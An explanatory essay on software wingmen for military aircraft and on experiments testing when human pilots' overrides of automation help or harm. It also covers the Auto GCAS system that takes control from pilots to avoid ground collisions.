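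In the United States, Soar Technology (SoarTech) built a simulated wingman for Army helicopters. These helicopters almost never fly alone, but the Army often used its detailed flight simulators one at a time. The company could build on TacAir-Soar, its earlier program for fixed-wing aircraft, which could accept new orders in flight. According to SoarTech, TacAir-Soar flew every US fixed-wing aircraft in a 1997 exercise for 48 hours without a break.

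*An Intelligent Synthetic Wingman for Army Rotary Wing Aircraft* (Jones, Wallace and Wessling, 2004) describes how the helicopter version handled several goals at once. A wingman attacking an area must find targets and move into a firing position, but also stay in formation and support its leader. The software kept both goals active and switched between small actions that served one or the other. When the situation changed, it automatically updated everything that depended on the change. For example, a new radar contact could lead it to infer a threat, work out the geometry, and activate a goal to evade or attack.

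In an emergency, the Air Force Institute's wingman gave its critical engine control of the whole aircraft. The Army design treated evasion as one goal among several, so the helicopter could in principle evade a threat while taking account of its leader. This is closer to how a human wingman behaves, but the helicopter's response is harder to predict because it depends on which goals are active and how their rules interact.

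The pilot gave orders aloud, as if to another human. Speech software converted them to text, and the wingman acknowledged each order in a synthetic voice before carrying it out. The acknowledgement was a small safeguard, because a pilot who heard the wrong order repeated could correct it early. The developers restricted the grammar pilots could use to get acceptable recognition rates, so the software might not recognize orders that a pilot improvised under pressure.

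Another weakness was that the new software could drift out of step with the simulation. Earlier versions had run in lockstep with it, which gave developers some control over reaction times. The new version ran separately, so either program could keep working while the other was idle. The wingman used only the latest information it had about the simulated world and queued its commands until the simulation could carry them out. An override sent through such a queue may take effect later than the pilot expects.

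Jones and colleagues give no measurements of how well the wingman flew or how often it misunderstood an order. According to Army SBIR's *Automated Wingman* (2012), a success story from the Army's small-business research programme, the finished AutoWingman could fly air assault, attack, close air support and search-and-rescue missions, and could take any role in the formation, including the lead. The company received a further $3.3 million in contracts, and parts of the technology went into air traffic control training and robot control.

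### Flight trials in 2004 and 2007

In June 2004, Boeing tried the arrangement in real aircraft. An officer in the back seat of an F-15E gave mission-level orders in plain English to a T-33, an old jet trainer that stood in for a drone. Software aboard the T-33 interpreted the orders, planned a route around prohibited areas and flew it. The flight came out of a DARPA programme on control software, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology supplied much of the planning and language software.

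The T-33 was a safe substitute because it had room for a safety pilot. The F-15E's crew could redirect the T-33 only by sending another order. One of them could supervise the wingman while the other flew, which is an advantage an F-22 pilot lacks. The flight showed that a spoken order could make another aircraft manoeuvre, but it offers little evidence on whether a lone pilot could keep control of a wingman.

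StrategyPage's *Droid Wingman Passes Flight Test* (2007) reports on a 2007 British trial of software that let the pilot of a single warplane control up to four nearby drones. The command aircraft was a modified Tornado. Only one of the four "drones" was a real aircraft, a converted BAC One-Eleven airliner with a crew aboard. Computers simulated the others.

The drones had to do most of the flying themselves, while the pilot acted as flight leader and gave them orders. StrategyPage argued that a pilot on the spot would see the situation better than a controller on the ground and could decide faster. That may well be true of events near the pilot's own aircraft. For four wingmen, perhaps well out of sight, it depends on how much attention the pilot can spare, and the report gives no measurements of workload, delay or mistaken orders.

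### ALPHA, a fuzzy-logic opponent

Fuzzy logic returned in 2015 with ALPHA, a program that a small Ohio company, Psibernetix, developed with the Air Force Research Laboratory. It controlled groups of simulated fighters in combat beyond visual range. Ernest and Cohen (2016) hoped in *Genetic Fuzzy based Artificial Intelligence for Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicle Control* that such software would eventually fly alongside human pilots, but ALPHA was first used as a simulated opponent for pilots in training.

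The main technical problem was the number of rules. ALPHA considered more than 150 inputs. If each had only three terms, such as "near", "medium" and "far", a single table covering every combination would need 3<sup>150</sup> rules, a 72-digit number. Psibernetix therefore divided the problem into a tree of small fuzzy systems. For example, two systems estimate how much danger an aircraft is in. The first combines the distance to an enemy with both aircraft's heights to give an effective range. The second combines that range with the enemy's bearing and rate of turn. With three terms per input, each system needs 27 rules, whereas one table for all five original inputs would need 243. However, the tree may miss interactions between inputs in different branches.

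A training program tuned ALPHA's rules by creating many versions of ALPHA, running each through simulated battles, scoring them and using the results to produce the next set. The score counted kills and losses, but it also fell whenever ALPHA's aircraft were in danger, so the training favoured versions that won without taking great risks.

The best-known test involved Gene Lee, a retired Air Force colonel and former instructor in enemy tactics. Lee controlled the blue side, which had two fighters with longer-range missiles and a supporting radar aircraft, against four red fighters controlled by ALPHA. He had easily beaten the laboratory's older software. Against the more mature ALPHA, he never scored a kill in repeated attempts and was shot down every time.

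The result is impressive but informal. ALPHA had twice as many aircraft, and Lee had co-written the paper and helped develop the software's tactics. Ernest and Cohen left formal results for later publications. Nick Ernest, who ran Psibernetix, also told a conference that 12 fighter pilots had flown simulated battles with and against ALPHA. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that ALPHA won many of these fights, including some with two aircraft on each side, although its aircraft could turn at only 1.9 g and accelerated more slowly than a minivan. Ernest cautioned that "this is not reality" and gave no overall record of wins and losses.

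ALPHA's speed matters more for override than its victories do. Running on one core of an ordinary processor, it could reassess the situation and revise its plans for four aircraft every 6.5 milliseconds. Ernest and Cohen put human visual reaction time at 0.15 to 0.30 seconds, so ALPHA could do this 23 to 46 times before a person began to respond. A lead can't approve or veto decisions at that rate. The lead could set a task, forbid certain actions in advance or order a withdrawal, but would have to leave individual turns to the software.

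Limits set in advance are useful only if the software stays within them, and fuzzy rules make this easier to check. ALPHA's developers could translate its rules into formal logic and use a program to test whether a stated property held for all possible starting conditions at once. The managers of the Pilot's Associate had no good method for this. Such a test can show, for example, that the rules never produce a command to fire at an aircraft labelled friendly, but not that the label is correct.

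None of the published tests measured how well a pilot could command ALPHA. In the battle with Lee, software controlled the movement and weapons of every red aircraft, and Lee tried to shoot them down. The 12 pilots apparently also flew alongside ALPHA, but the reported results cover only the fights against it.

### The Tactical Battle Manager

The Naval Research Laboratory designed its Tactical Battle Manager from the start to work with a human lead. *NRL’s UAV ‘Wingman’ Technology Used in Air Combat Trials* (Parry, 2017) describes simulations in which a person controlled the lead aircraft and assigned goals to wingmen, each of which had its own copy of the software. A new goal from the lead immediately replaced the current one. The wingman could also change its goal by itself, an ability the laboratory called goal reasoning.

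The software first judged from each enemy's direction, speed and height whether it was attacking or evading, and which aircraft it was targeting. A fast, simplified simulation then predicted what should happen next. If something different happened, such as an enemy launching a missile or turning towards the wingman, rules written by experts determined whether the change justified a new goal. An attack begun at close range would justify one, but the same attack begun from far away might not. The planner then simulated several possible responses and chose the one that best served the goal.

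Justin Karneeb, an engineer at the laboratory's partner Knexus Research, told the defence technology outlet C4ISRNET that the wingman's software could recommend a better sub-goal to the lead pilot. If the pilot was not accessible, the software had "the leeway to pursue these objectives". This was close to management by consent while contact lasted, but an enemy who jammed the link would also remove the need for approval.

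There is a good case for letting a wingman act without permission when it can't reach its lead, because a wingman that waits may be useless or destroyed. The risk is that the software treats a busy lead as an absent one. David Aha, who led the work, mentioned both a broken link and an operator who was unavailable "for some other reason". A pilot who doesn't respond to a recommendation while dodging a missile may disagree with it or may not have seen it.

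The safeguard was a mission briefing, which the developers copied from human practice. It could, for example, restrict the wingman to targets the commander had already marked, and the restriction would hold even without a link. Somebody had to choose these limits before knowing what would happen, as with the permissions pilots gave the Pilot's Associate before take-off.

The developers measured the software's combat performance more carefully than any earlier wingman team had. In 200 simulated battles between teams of four, it won 165, drew 30 and lost 5 against scripted opponents that former pilots had helped design. It also beat versions of itself in which the developers had simplified one component at a time, which suggests that each component, including prediction and planning, contributed. Some more advanced algorithms made the whole system worse because they took too long to run.

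These battles had no human lead. Each aircraft began with the goal of destroying the enemy while limiting its own side's losses, so the scores show what the wingman could do on its own. In separate studies, expert pilots reported a positive attitude towards trusting the software with a wingman under their command, but Parry gives no figures. Their opinions also don't show whether they would have noticed a bad choice of goal, or whether their corrections would have improved on the software's decisions. While the Air Force was testing wingman software in a real F-16 in the Have Raider tests, Aha still expected the Navy's version to need tight limits on what it was allowed to do.

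## Experiments on accepting, vetoing and overriding automation, 1994 to 2022

No team that built simulated wingmen before 2017 published a measurement of whether a human lead's corrections improved the result. Researchers had been studying that question in other settings since the early 1990s, with airline pilots, helicopter pilots, air traffic controllers and people supervising several drones from a desk. In a typical experiment, software proposes answers, some of them deliberately wrong, and participants decide what to do.

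The findings depend heavily on which comparison the researchers make. Comparing people who had automated advice with people who had none tests whether the advice helps. Few researchers have tested whether override helps, which requires comparing software that people can correct with the same software left alone.

### Airline pilots and a route between two storms

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, tested 30 pilots from eight major airlines. The pilots had flown an average of 9,300 commercial hours. They used a desktop program to reroute an airliner around bad weather, spending about half of a three-hour session learning the program and then working through four cases.

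All thirty pilots had the same weather maps and could sketch a route by clicking on navigation points one at a time, while the computer filled in fuel, arrival time and recommended heights. Ten pilots could only sketch. Another ten could also ask the computer for the shortest route that kept turbulence and rain below limits they chose. For the last ten, the computer displayed a suggested route at the start of each case, based on a forecast of no turbulence or rain along the way.

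The software treated forecasts as certain. On a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, this led it to suggest an eastern route between two severe thunderstorm cells that might grow and merge. The researchers had picked the case because the suggestion was poor. Four of the ten pilots who were automatically shown the route chose it, as did three of the ten who could ask for a route and one of the ten who sketched their own.

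Good advice from the computer helped pilots choose the better route. On a flight from Oakland to Joliet, they could pass north or south of a line of storms, and the winds made north clearly better. The southern route used about 3% more fuel and took eight minutes longer. All ten pilots who received an automatic suggestion went north, as did nine of those who could ask for one, but only six of those who sketched their own routes. Three of the pilots who sketched never looked at the wind map.

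Each group in the San Antonio case had only ten pilots, so a gap at least as large as four against one would turn up by chance about three times in ten even if the suggestion had no effect. The evidence that the suggestion influenced pilots is much stronger for a flight from Portland to Northbrook, where 18 of the 20 pilots with route-finding software took the computer's path and only two of the ten sketchers did. Six sketchers took a path further from the storm. Both paths were reasonable, so this case shows that the software changed pilots' choices but not that it made those choices worse.

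The pilots' behaviour doesn't fit well with the explanation that they accepted whatever the computer offered. In the San Antonio case, nine of the ten pilots with the automatic suggestion worked out routes on more than one side of the weather, compared with five of the sketchers. One of the nine sketched a western route and rejected it solely because moderate turbulence was forecast for its last third. He then took the computer's eastern route without examining the storms beside it as closely, although he said afterwards that he preferred the western one.

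Sketching seems to have protected pilots because it made them build the route one leg at a time. To choose the next leg, they had to zoom in on the map, where they could see how close the storm was and think about what would happen if it moved. A flight lead has much less time for this. Sketching also produced some bad routes, including one around the eastern side of the San Antonio storms that used 24% more fuel than the sensible western route.

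The fourth case, a single storm near Dallas, had fewer plausible routes, and the software made no clear difference. A third of the pilots chose to pass south, accepting about 2% more fuel and three extra minutes to stay clear of the storm, which was drifting north-east. Layton and colleagues treated these choices as a reasonable difference in how pilots value safety, but a count of wrongful overrides based only on fuel and time would include them as mistakes.

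### Helicopter pilots who preferred the worse adviser

A later experiment at Delft University of Technology compared advice with another kind of help (Friesen, Borst and colleagues, *Human-automation interaction for helicopter flight*, 2022). In March 2021, eight helicopter pilots, five with private licences and three with commercial or higher ones, flew in a simulator. They had to reach a series of targets, avoid circular areas of bad weather, and judge whether their fuel would last.

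Each pilot flew with three displays. The baseline display showed the helicopter, the targets and the weather. The advisory display added one recommended route. The third display instead let the pilot choose a turning point. Ellipses marked how much distance a turn at each point would add, and a shaded area marked the points that avoided the weather.

Both kinds of help used the same algorithm. It laid a grid of about 20,000 points between the helicopter and the next target, each a possible place to turn. It discarded any point whose route would enter bad weather and calculated the extra distance for the rest. The advisory display drew the shortest safe route the algorithm found. Since the algorithm considered only one turn per leg, it couldn't find a route that needed two.

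The researchers used that limit to create a situation the software was not designed to handle. The shortest route went through a gap between two weather areas and required two turns. All eight pilots found this route with the baseline display and seven found it with the display of options, but only two did with the advisory display. The other six followed advice that took them around both areas.

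In another situation, a new weather area appeared partway through the flight. The pilots could see it on the map, but the algorithm did not account for it and recommended a route straight through it. Four of the eight pilots rejected that route but still went round the area on the side the software had suggested, although the other side was shorter.

Across both situations, the pilots made the best choice in 6 of 16 cases with the advisory display and in 14 of 16 with each of the others. The difference was statistically significant for the hidden gap, but for the new weather area it missed the stricter threshold that the researchers used because they ran several tests.

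After the new weather appeared, three of seven pilots using the advisory display said they could complete the leg and then ran out of fuel. All three had taken the longer way round. One pilot made the same mistake with the display of options, and none did with the baseline. (The researchers left one pilot out of the fuel results because of a problem with the controls.) On the course without unexpected weather, however, there were no overoptimistic forecasts for the whole course with the advisory display, compared with four with the baseline and five with the display of options, so the pilots had good reason to like the advice when it worked.

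The pilots rated the advisory display highest overall, and they still favoured it when new weather had made its route unusable. Their ratings of workload and awareness did not differ significantly between displays. That preference is a problem for any evaluation that relies on pilots' opinions, including the one in 1998 in which helicopter crews rated the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate favourably. DARPA later looked for measures of trust that did not depend only on asking pilots.

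In the Delft experiment, "best" meant shortest, and most of the poor choices only added distance, so the result doesn't establish that advice made flying dangerous. The weather areas also had fixed edges, which made it safe to fly between them. On the route to San Antonio, the gap between storms looked safe but was dangerous, so a pilot who had learned from the Delft simulator always to look for a gap would choose badly there.

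For a wingman's display, the options approach is attractive because it could show a flight lead which areas the jet can reach and still get home, instead of one proposed track. But pilots found the Delft version hard to learn, and several complained about the work it caused, which a fighter pilot in combat would probably tolerate even less. Some never used it to set a turning point.

### Reliability and the cost of a wrong recommendation

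These experiments show two forms of automation bias. The pilot bound for San Antonio kept a recommendation because he judged the alternative more strictly. The Delft pilots who encountered new weather knew the recommendation was wrong, but it still influenced the correction they chose. Requiring pilots to click "approve" wouldn't prevent either form of bias.

In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) had 18 participants choose which weapon or unit should engage which target. The automation was right on either 60% or 80% of trials. Some versions only organised the relevant information, while others recommended decisions. Reliable automation made participants faster. When the 80% reliable automation failed, accuracy suffered more with recommendations than with organised information. At 60% reliability,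 failures hurt performance with both.

A plausible explanation is that people who receive a usually correct recommendation stop working through the underlying data, so they are poorly prepared to decide for themselves when it is wrong. Organising the information saves them time but leaves the decision to them. This doesn't help if the information is false, which may be why the advantage disappeared at the lower reliability.

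Professional training doesn't remove the problem. Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, found that controllers detected conflicts between aircraft better and sooner with reliable automation than by hand, but performed significantly worse when the automation was imperfect. They tended to do worse when it missed conflicts than when it raised false alarms, though the difference was marginal. A miss is harder to override because nothing appears on the screen to reject, and a flight lead faces the same difficulty when an automated wingman flies past a target without reporting it.

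### Consent and exception with several drones

The first experiments involved one aircraft. An operator supervising several has to decide which of them needs attention before deciding whether its software is right. *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity* (Ruff, Narayanan and Draper, 2002) reports an experiment in which 12 participants searched for targets with one, two or four simulated drones. It compares manual control with management by consent and management by exception. The decision aid was always correct for half of the participants and correct 95% of the time for the other half. The participants didn't know which they had.

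Performance was clearly better under management by consent than under either alternative. This suggests that software can do most of the work without the operator losing track of what it is doing, provided it waits for the operator's approval before acting. The effects on workload, trust and awareness were less consistent, because they also depended on the number of drones and the reliability of the aid.

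That is useful evidence for consent, but the test conditions were fairly easy. The less reliable aid made only one error in 20, and six people saw those errors, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well operators catch rare mistakes. The participants were also free to watch the drones and answer requests, but a lead defending against a missile may not be.

A few years later, a NATO group with members from seven countries considered the ratio of operators to vehicles. Draper, Reising and Taylor (2006), in *Unmanned Military Vehicles*, discuss moving from three operators for one vehicle to one operator for three. They thought this would require more automation, but warned that automation is "brittle" because designers fix its methods in advance, so it can't resolve circumstances they didn't foresee. An operator who depends on it almost completely will be overloaded as soon as something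 abnormal happens. The operator may also see the situation only through a narrow "keyhole", because the data link can't carry everything the vehicle's sensors collect.

### Correcting a plan for four vehicles

The most direct test of override came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, Cummings, How and colleagues compared people who corrected an automated planner with someone who always obeyed it. Each operator used a desktop simulator to supervise two search drones, an armed drone and an uncrewed boat. They had to find and track moving targets and destroy the hostile ones.

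The vehicles divided the tasks by auction. Each calculated how much an extra task would improve its own plan's score and bid that amount. The vehicles exchanged bids, and the highest bidder took the task. With four vehicles and ten tasks, this took less than a second. Operators approved the list of tasks but never assigned one to a particular vehicle. The vehicles could then swap tasks among themselves without further approval.

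A vehicle with time to spare searched for new targets, but it planned only four waypoints ahead because the computation grew quickly with distance. It could therefore keep searching nearby ground and neglect a promising area further off. An operator who saw this could add a search task in that area, and the auction would assign a vehicle to it.

Thirty-one people took part in three ten-minute sessions each. The software prompted them to consider a new plan every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. Only nine generally did so. These nine accepted most of the plans but changed about 30% of them, usually after asking the planner what would happen if it included a particular task. For comparison, one person ran 27 sessions, accepting every plan and adding no searches.

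The nine found up to 50% more targets than the obedient operator, and over 20% more at every prompting rate. They also searched up to 30% more of the area when prompts came every 30 or 45 seconds. At 120 seconds, the difference in area disappeared, probably because the vehicles had more uninterrupted time to search by themselves. Tracking and destroying targets didn't improve. Software could already keep track of targets 79% to 99% of the time, and positioning the armed drone followed clear rules.

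The operators helped where they could look further ahead than the planner, but they did not improve rapid calculations. This suggests that a flight lead's best use of override is to redirect a wingman's search or change its priorities, while leaving the interception geometry to the software.

The size of the benefit is less certain. The comparison included only the nine people who had worked with the planner as instructed, who were also the best performers, and left out the other 22. It therefore doesn't show that an average operator would have beaten the planner. The obedient operator accepted every plan and never added a search, so the experiment can't separate the effect of vetoing plans from that of adding searches. Much of the gain may have come from added searches and little from vetoes.

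These nine participants had played more video games than average and had no military experience. Participants with military experience tended to view uncrewed vehicles negatively. With so few people, this is only weak evidence, but it matters for automated wingmen because every flight lead will be a military pilot with strong views about how a wingman should fly.

### Replanning too often

In *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, a 2010 paper on the same kind of simulation, Cummings, Clare and Hart reported that rapid replanning could raise workload and lower the performance of the whole system. Operators who ignored the planner's prompts and imposed their own rapid replans made both problems worse. About 35% of participants said the planner was frustrating.

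One remedy is to let operators decide how often the software interrupts them. Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012), in *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, gave 29 people a dial to set the time between prompts. The interval started at 30, 45 or 120 seconds, and operators could change it to anything from one second to six minutes or turn the prompts off. They used the dial in 54 of 87 sessions.

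Operators didn't move far from their starting settings. The median operator's average setting was 30 seconds when prompts began at 30 seconds, 45 when they began at 45, and 93 when they began at 120. Operators who started at 30 seconds found the fewest targets and lost track of them most often. Those who started at 45 destroyed the most hostile targets.

The starting interval had no significant effect on how often operators opened the planner, on average, or on how busy they were. The interruptions themselves may have caused the harm, because they pull attention away from the map even when the operator carries on with something else. Operators don't seem to have noticed the harm, since their average confidence rating was about 3 out of 5 in all three conditions. A lead therefore probably can't be relied on to notice that a badly chosen alert setting is making the formation perform worse.

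Operators who started with 120-second gaps usually chose to hear from the planner sooner, and the researchers suspected they were bored. *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (Hart, 2010) studied how people cope with prolonged low workload while supervising a similar network of vehicles. A flight lead is unlikely to be bored in combat, but might be during the hours of patrol beforehand, when a wingman could still drift out of place or burn too much fuel.

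### How many wingmen a lead can supervise

Earlier work on supervising several vehicles found that performance can drop significantly once operators are busy more than 70% of the time. The nine successful operators were busy for 44% of the session on average, so by this measure they had plenty of spare capacity. But the measure excluded time spent just watching, and the operators had no aircraft of their own to fly.

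A pilot could quickly use up the margin. Suppose flying and fighting a single-seat jet keeps the lead busy 40% of the time, and each wingman asks for a decision every two minutes. If the lead needs 15 seconds to look at the display, understand the request and answer, each wingman takes 12.5% of the lead's time. Two wingmen bring the total to 65%, and a third brings it to 77.5%.

If a jammed link doubles the time it takes to understand each request, two wingmen bring the total to 90%. The lead can then read less carefully, leave requests unanswered or pay less attention to flying. The number of wingmen a pilot can manage in good conditions is therefore a poor guide to the number a pilot can correct when several things go wrong. Better automation might raise both numbers by sending fewer requests, though the remaining requests would tend to be harder.

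The 70% figure may be too generous for a cockpit. Clare and colleagues' participants were between 18 and 31, only about a third had any military experience, and they sat at a desk wearing headphones. The drone studies generally relied on students or other volunteers at desktop simulators. The experiments involved no acceleration, fear or risk of flying into the ground. In the MIT comparison with an obedient operator, the vehicles couldn't be destroyed and the targets didn't react to them.

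None of these experiments put a fighter pilot in charge of a wingman while an enemy was trying to deceive them both. The lack of an adaptive enemy could bias the results in either direction. An enemy who learned the planner's habits would create more errors for a human to catch, which would make override more valuable. But the same enemy could also jam the link or feed false contacts to the display, and the human would then catch fewer errors.

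### When overriding helps: an illustrative calculation

A simple formula shows why one study can find that human intervention helps while another finds that people handle advice badly. Suppose the automation makes the right choice with probability *r*. A human corrects a wrong choice with probability *h*, and replaces a right choice with a wrong one with probability *f*.

Without a human, the success rate is *r*. With one, it is *r*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *r*)*h*. Subtracting *r* gives the change that override makes:

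(1 − *r*)*h* − *rf*

The first term is the share of decisions the human rescues, and the second is the share the human spoils. The values below are invented, on the assumption that a rescue gains as much as a spoiled decision loses.

| Situation | *r* | *h* | *f* | Rescued | Spoiled | Change in success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good automation, well-informed human | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.09 | −0.03 |
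| Weaker automation, well-informed human | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.07 | +0.11 |
| Weaker automation, poorly informed human | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.14 | −0.05 |

In the first row, the automation gets 90 of every 100 decisions right. The human fixes six of its ten errors but spoils nine good decisions, so the formation would do better without the corrections. The same human clearly improves the results when the automation is right only 70% of the time. The break-even point is *r* = *h*/(*h* + *f*), which is about 0.86 for this human.

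In the third row, the automation is as weak as in the second, but bad data or a poor link has also made the human worse, so override does harm. This result is uncomfortable because people most want a human to step in when conditions are degraded. It matters whether the fault affects only the wingman, so that the lead can still see what is happening, or affects the information they share.

The experiments give only rough values for *h*. Six of the ten airline pilots who automatically received the poor San Antonio route avoided it, giving an *h* of 0.6. The Delft pilots made the best choice in 6 of the 16 cases where the advisory display's software had missed it, giving an *h* of about 0.38. There is much less evidence on *f*, because researchers who study automation bias plant bad advice and count how often people accept it, but less often count how often people reject good advice. None of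 the ten airline pilots rejected the good northern route to Joliet, but ten single choices are too few to show that *f* is close to zero.

The two probabilities also change with *r*. People who repeatedly see the automation succeed may check it less, which would lower *h*, and may interfere less, which would lower *f*. If the automation is right 98% of the time and the human now catches only 30% of its errors, override helps only if the human spoils fewer than about one in 160 good decisions, a demanding standard for a pilot who is also flying a fighter.

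The answer can reverse when one kind of mistake does more harm than the other. If letting an error through is *k* times as harmful as spoiling a good choice, override is worthwhile when *k*(1 − *r*)*h* is greater than *rf*. For the human in the first row, *k* must be above 1.5. A needless veto of a search track and a missed error in that track might be about equally harmful, so the lead should usually leave the track alone. If the software is about to fire at a friendly aircraft, *k* could be in the hundreds, so a human who vetoes some good shots may still be well worth having, even if those vetoes lower the overall success rate.

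## When the aircraft overrides the pilot: automatic ground collision avoidance since 2014

Since 2014, software in some US fighters has corrected the pilot, the reverse of the desktop experiments, in which people corrected software. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes the controls when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, flies it clear and returns control to the pilot. It provides firmer evidence on override than experiments with volunteers at a desk, because ordinary squadrons use it, the pilot can override it, and investigators can count the aircraft it saves.

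Automatic ground collision avoidance is much simpler than an automated wingman. The software only has to work out whether the aircraft will hit the ground, which doesn't depend on tactics. It runs in the pilot's own aircraft, so there is no radio link between pilot and software for an enemy to jam. Engineers have since used similar software to monitor AI pilots, as a form of run-time assurance.

Auto GCAS is meant to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, unaware of the danger or too late to avoid it. The Air Force estimated that such crashes caused 75% of F-16 deaths and 26% of aircraft losses, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF to Begin Fielding F-16 Collision Avoidance System*. Some of these pilots lose their sense of which way is up in cloud or at night, and others black out in a hard turn as blood drains from the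 brain. A blackout lasts 12 seconds on average and recovery takes another 15, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025). A jet descending at 125 metres per second would lose about 3,400 metres in those 27 seconds.

Cockpit warnings had not solved the problem of ground collisions. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) point out in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* that an unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning. A conscious pilot may misread it or fly the wrong escape maneuver, and pilots learn to distrust warnings after false alarms.

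### Three decades of development

NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory began work on automatic ground collision avoidance in the mid-1980s, according to Space Daily's *NASA Pioneered Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Operational*. They used a research version of the F-16. Skoog's 2009 NASA briefing, *Flight Testing ACAT/FRRP*, reports more than 2,500 automatic recoveries over 22 years and evaluations by more than 40 pilots. The system saved the test aircraft in 1995.

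The Swedish air force joined the Americans for tests in 1998. The team flew more than 350 test manoeuvres in 29 flights, including dives at the ground and at mountainsides. They wanted to know whether the system could prevent crashes and where it would interfere with normal tactics.

According to Air Combat Command, the automatic ground collision avoidance system worked fully in the early 1990s, but the programme stopped because of data on crashes by disoriented pilots. In 2003, Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed the programme and found inconsistencies. A new series of tests ended in 2010 after 103 flights, according to Wright-Patterson AFB's *AFRL concludes Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance flight testing* (2010). The F-16 fleet began receiving the system in 2014. The F-35A followed in 2019, seven years ahead of plan, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

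### From terrain map to pull-up

The system needs no extra sensors. It takes the aircraft's position from the navigation system and looks up the surrounding terrain in a stored map of ground heights. Skoog's briefing describes the steps.

The software scans a fan-shaped or circular area of the map that the aircraft could reach, depending on the manoeuvre. It groups the points by distance and keeps only the highest one in each distance band, which reduces the three-dimensional landscape to a side-on profile that a computer can check quickly. Keeping the highest points is cautious, and presumably means the software sometimes treats a peak beside the flight path as if it were straight ahead.

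Next, the software predicts where the aircraft would go if a recovery began now. It assumes a short delay, then a roll to wings level, a 5 g pull and a climb. The prediction accounts for the aircraft's weight, stores and available thrust.

The software then compares this recovery path with the terrain profile, and repeats the whole calculation continuously. As long as the recovery path clears the ground, the system does not intervene, even if the aircraft is diving straight at a hillside. When the recovery path touches the profile, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up until it is clear of the terrain, and then returns control to the pilot.

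Using the recovery path lets a pilot dive at a target without interference. An aircraft on a strafing run is on course to hit the ground for most of the dive, so a system that reacted to its present course would interrupt nearly every attack.

### How much height a recovery takes

Suppose a fighter is flying at 250 metres per second in a 30-degree dive with its wings level. In a 5 g pull-up, the wings produce a force of five times the aircraft's weight. Gravity offsets about one of those five, which leaves about 4 g to bend the flight path upwards. The radius of the curve is the speed squared divided by this acceleration:

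250² / (4 × 9.81) ≈ 1,600 m

The aircraft loses about 210 metres of height between the start of the pull and level flight, which is the radius multiplied by (1 − cos 30°). The pull takes a little over three seconds. Each second of delay before the pull adds 250 × sin 30° = 125 metres to the height lost.

A pilot who starts to pull up 400 metres above flat ground will clear it by about 190 metres, but one who starts a second and a half later will barely miss it. If the aircraft is upside down, the pilot must first roll it upright, and it loses roughly another 125 metres of height for every second of rolling.

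| Dive and pull-up at 250 m/s | Height lost in the pull-up | Height lost per second of delay |
|---|---|---|
| 30° dive, 5 g | 210 m | 125 m |
| 60° dive, 5 g | 800 m | 217 m |
| 30° dive, 2 g | 850 m | 125 m |

These figures are approximate because they assume constant speed and an instant 5 g, but one real recovery came close to them. In March 2021, an F-22 pilot practising a dogfight over the Pacific lost sight of the other aircraft and dived towards the sea while searching for it. According to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*, the system took over at about 1,380 metres, with the nose 42 degrees down and the jet flying at some 360 metres per second. The aircraft came within about 530 metres of the water, so it lost about 850 metres of height, compared with the 840 the formula gives. The match is partly luck, because the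 article doesn't give the force of the pull or the time spent rolling.

The table also shows why a fixed warning height works badly. If designers set it at 800 metres to suit the 60-degree dive, the system would act nearly five seconds too early in the 30-degree one. Earlier efforts had measured distance above the ground. The Auto GCAS engineers instead measured the number of seconds left before even a perfect recovery would fail, which Skoog calls the available reaction time.

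### Why the system waits

The designers worked to three rules, in order of priority:

1. Do no harm. The system should act only when it is reasonably certain not to make things worse.
2. Do not impede the pilot. It should stay out of the way of normal flying, including low and aggressive flying.
3. Avoid the collision.

Preventing crashes comes last among Auto GCAS's design priorities, which means the designers accepted some crashes that a system quicker to intervene would have stopped. They did so because pilots can switch the system off. A needless 5 g pull-up can spoil an attack or lift the aircraft out of the cover of a valley and into view of enemy radar. A pilot who has been through that a few times has good reason to turn the system off, and then it offers no protection.

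In civil aviation, pilots of light aircraft often ignore or disable systems that give too many needless alerts, according to *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024), a study for the US aviation regulator. Crash rates in these aircraft remain high even with terrain warnings on board.

The formula for judging human override also applies when software overrides the pilot. Suppose, for illustration, that one low dive in 100,000 would end in a crash without the system, that the software prevents 98% of those crashes, and that a crash does as much harm as 1,000 needless pull-ups. The system is then worth having only if it interrupts fewer than about one safe dive in 100. Pilots are nearly always right about where the ground is, so software that overrides them has to be very selective.

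To find out how late an automatic recovery had to begin to avoid being a nuisance, the engineers asked pilots to fly at terrain in various conditions and recover by hand when they reached their own limit of comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety at that moment, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to. Lyons and colleagues use the term "nuisance budget" for the time between the point when a recovery would no longer seem premature to the pilot and the point when the aircraft's best recovery would only just clear the ground.

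Test crews simulated every run first and began with at least four seconds of available reaction time. For runs that recreated particular accidents, they reduced this to three seconds, then two, then a minimum of 1.5, stopping earlier if the crew became uncomfortable. In the 30-degree dive above, 1.5 seconds corresponds to about 190 metres.

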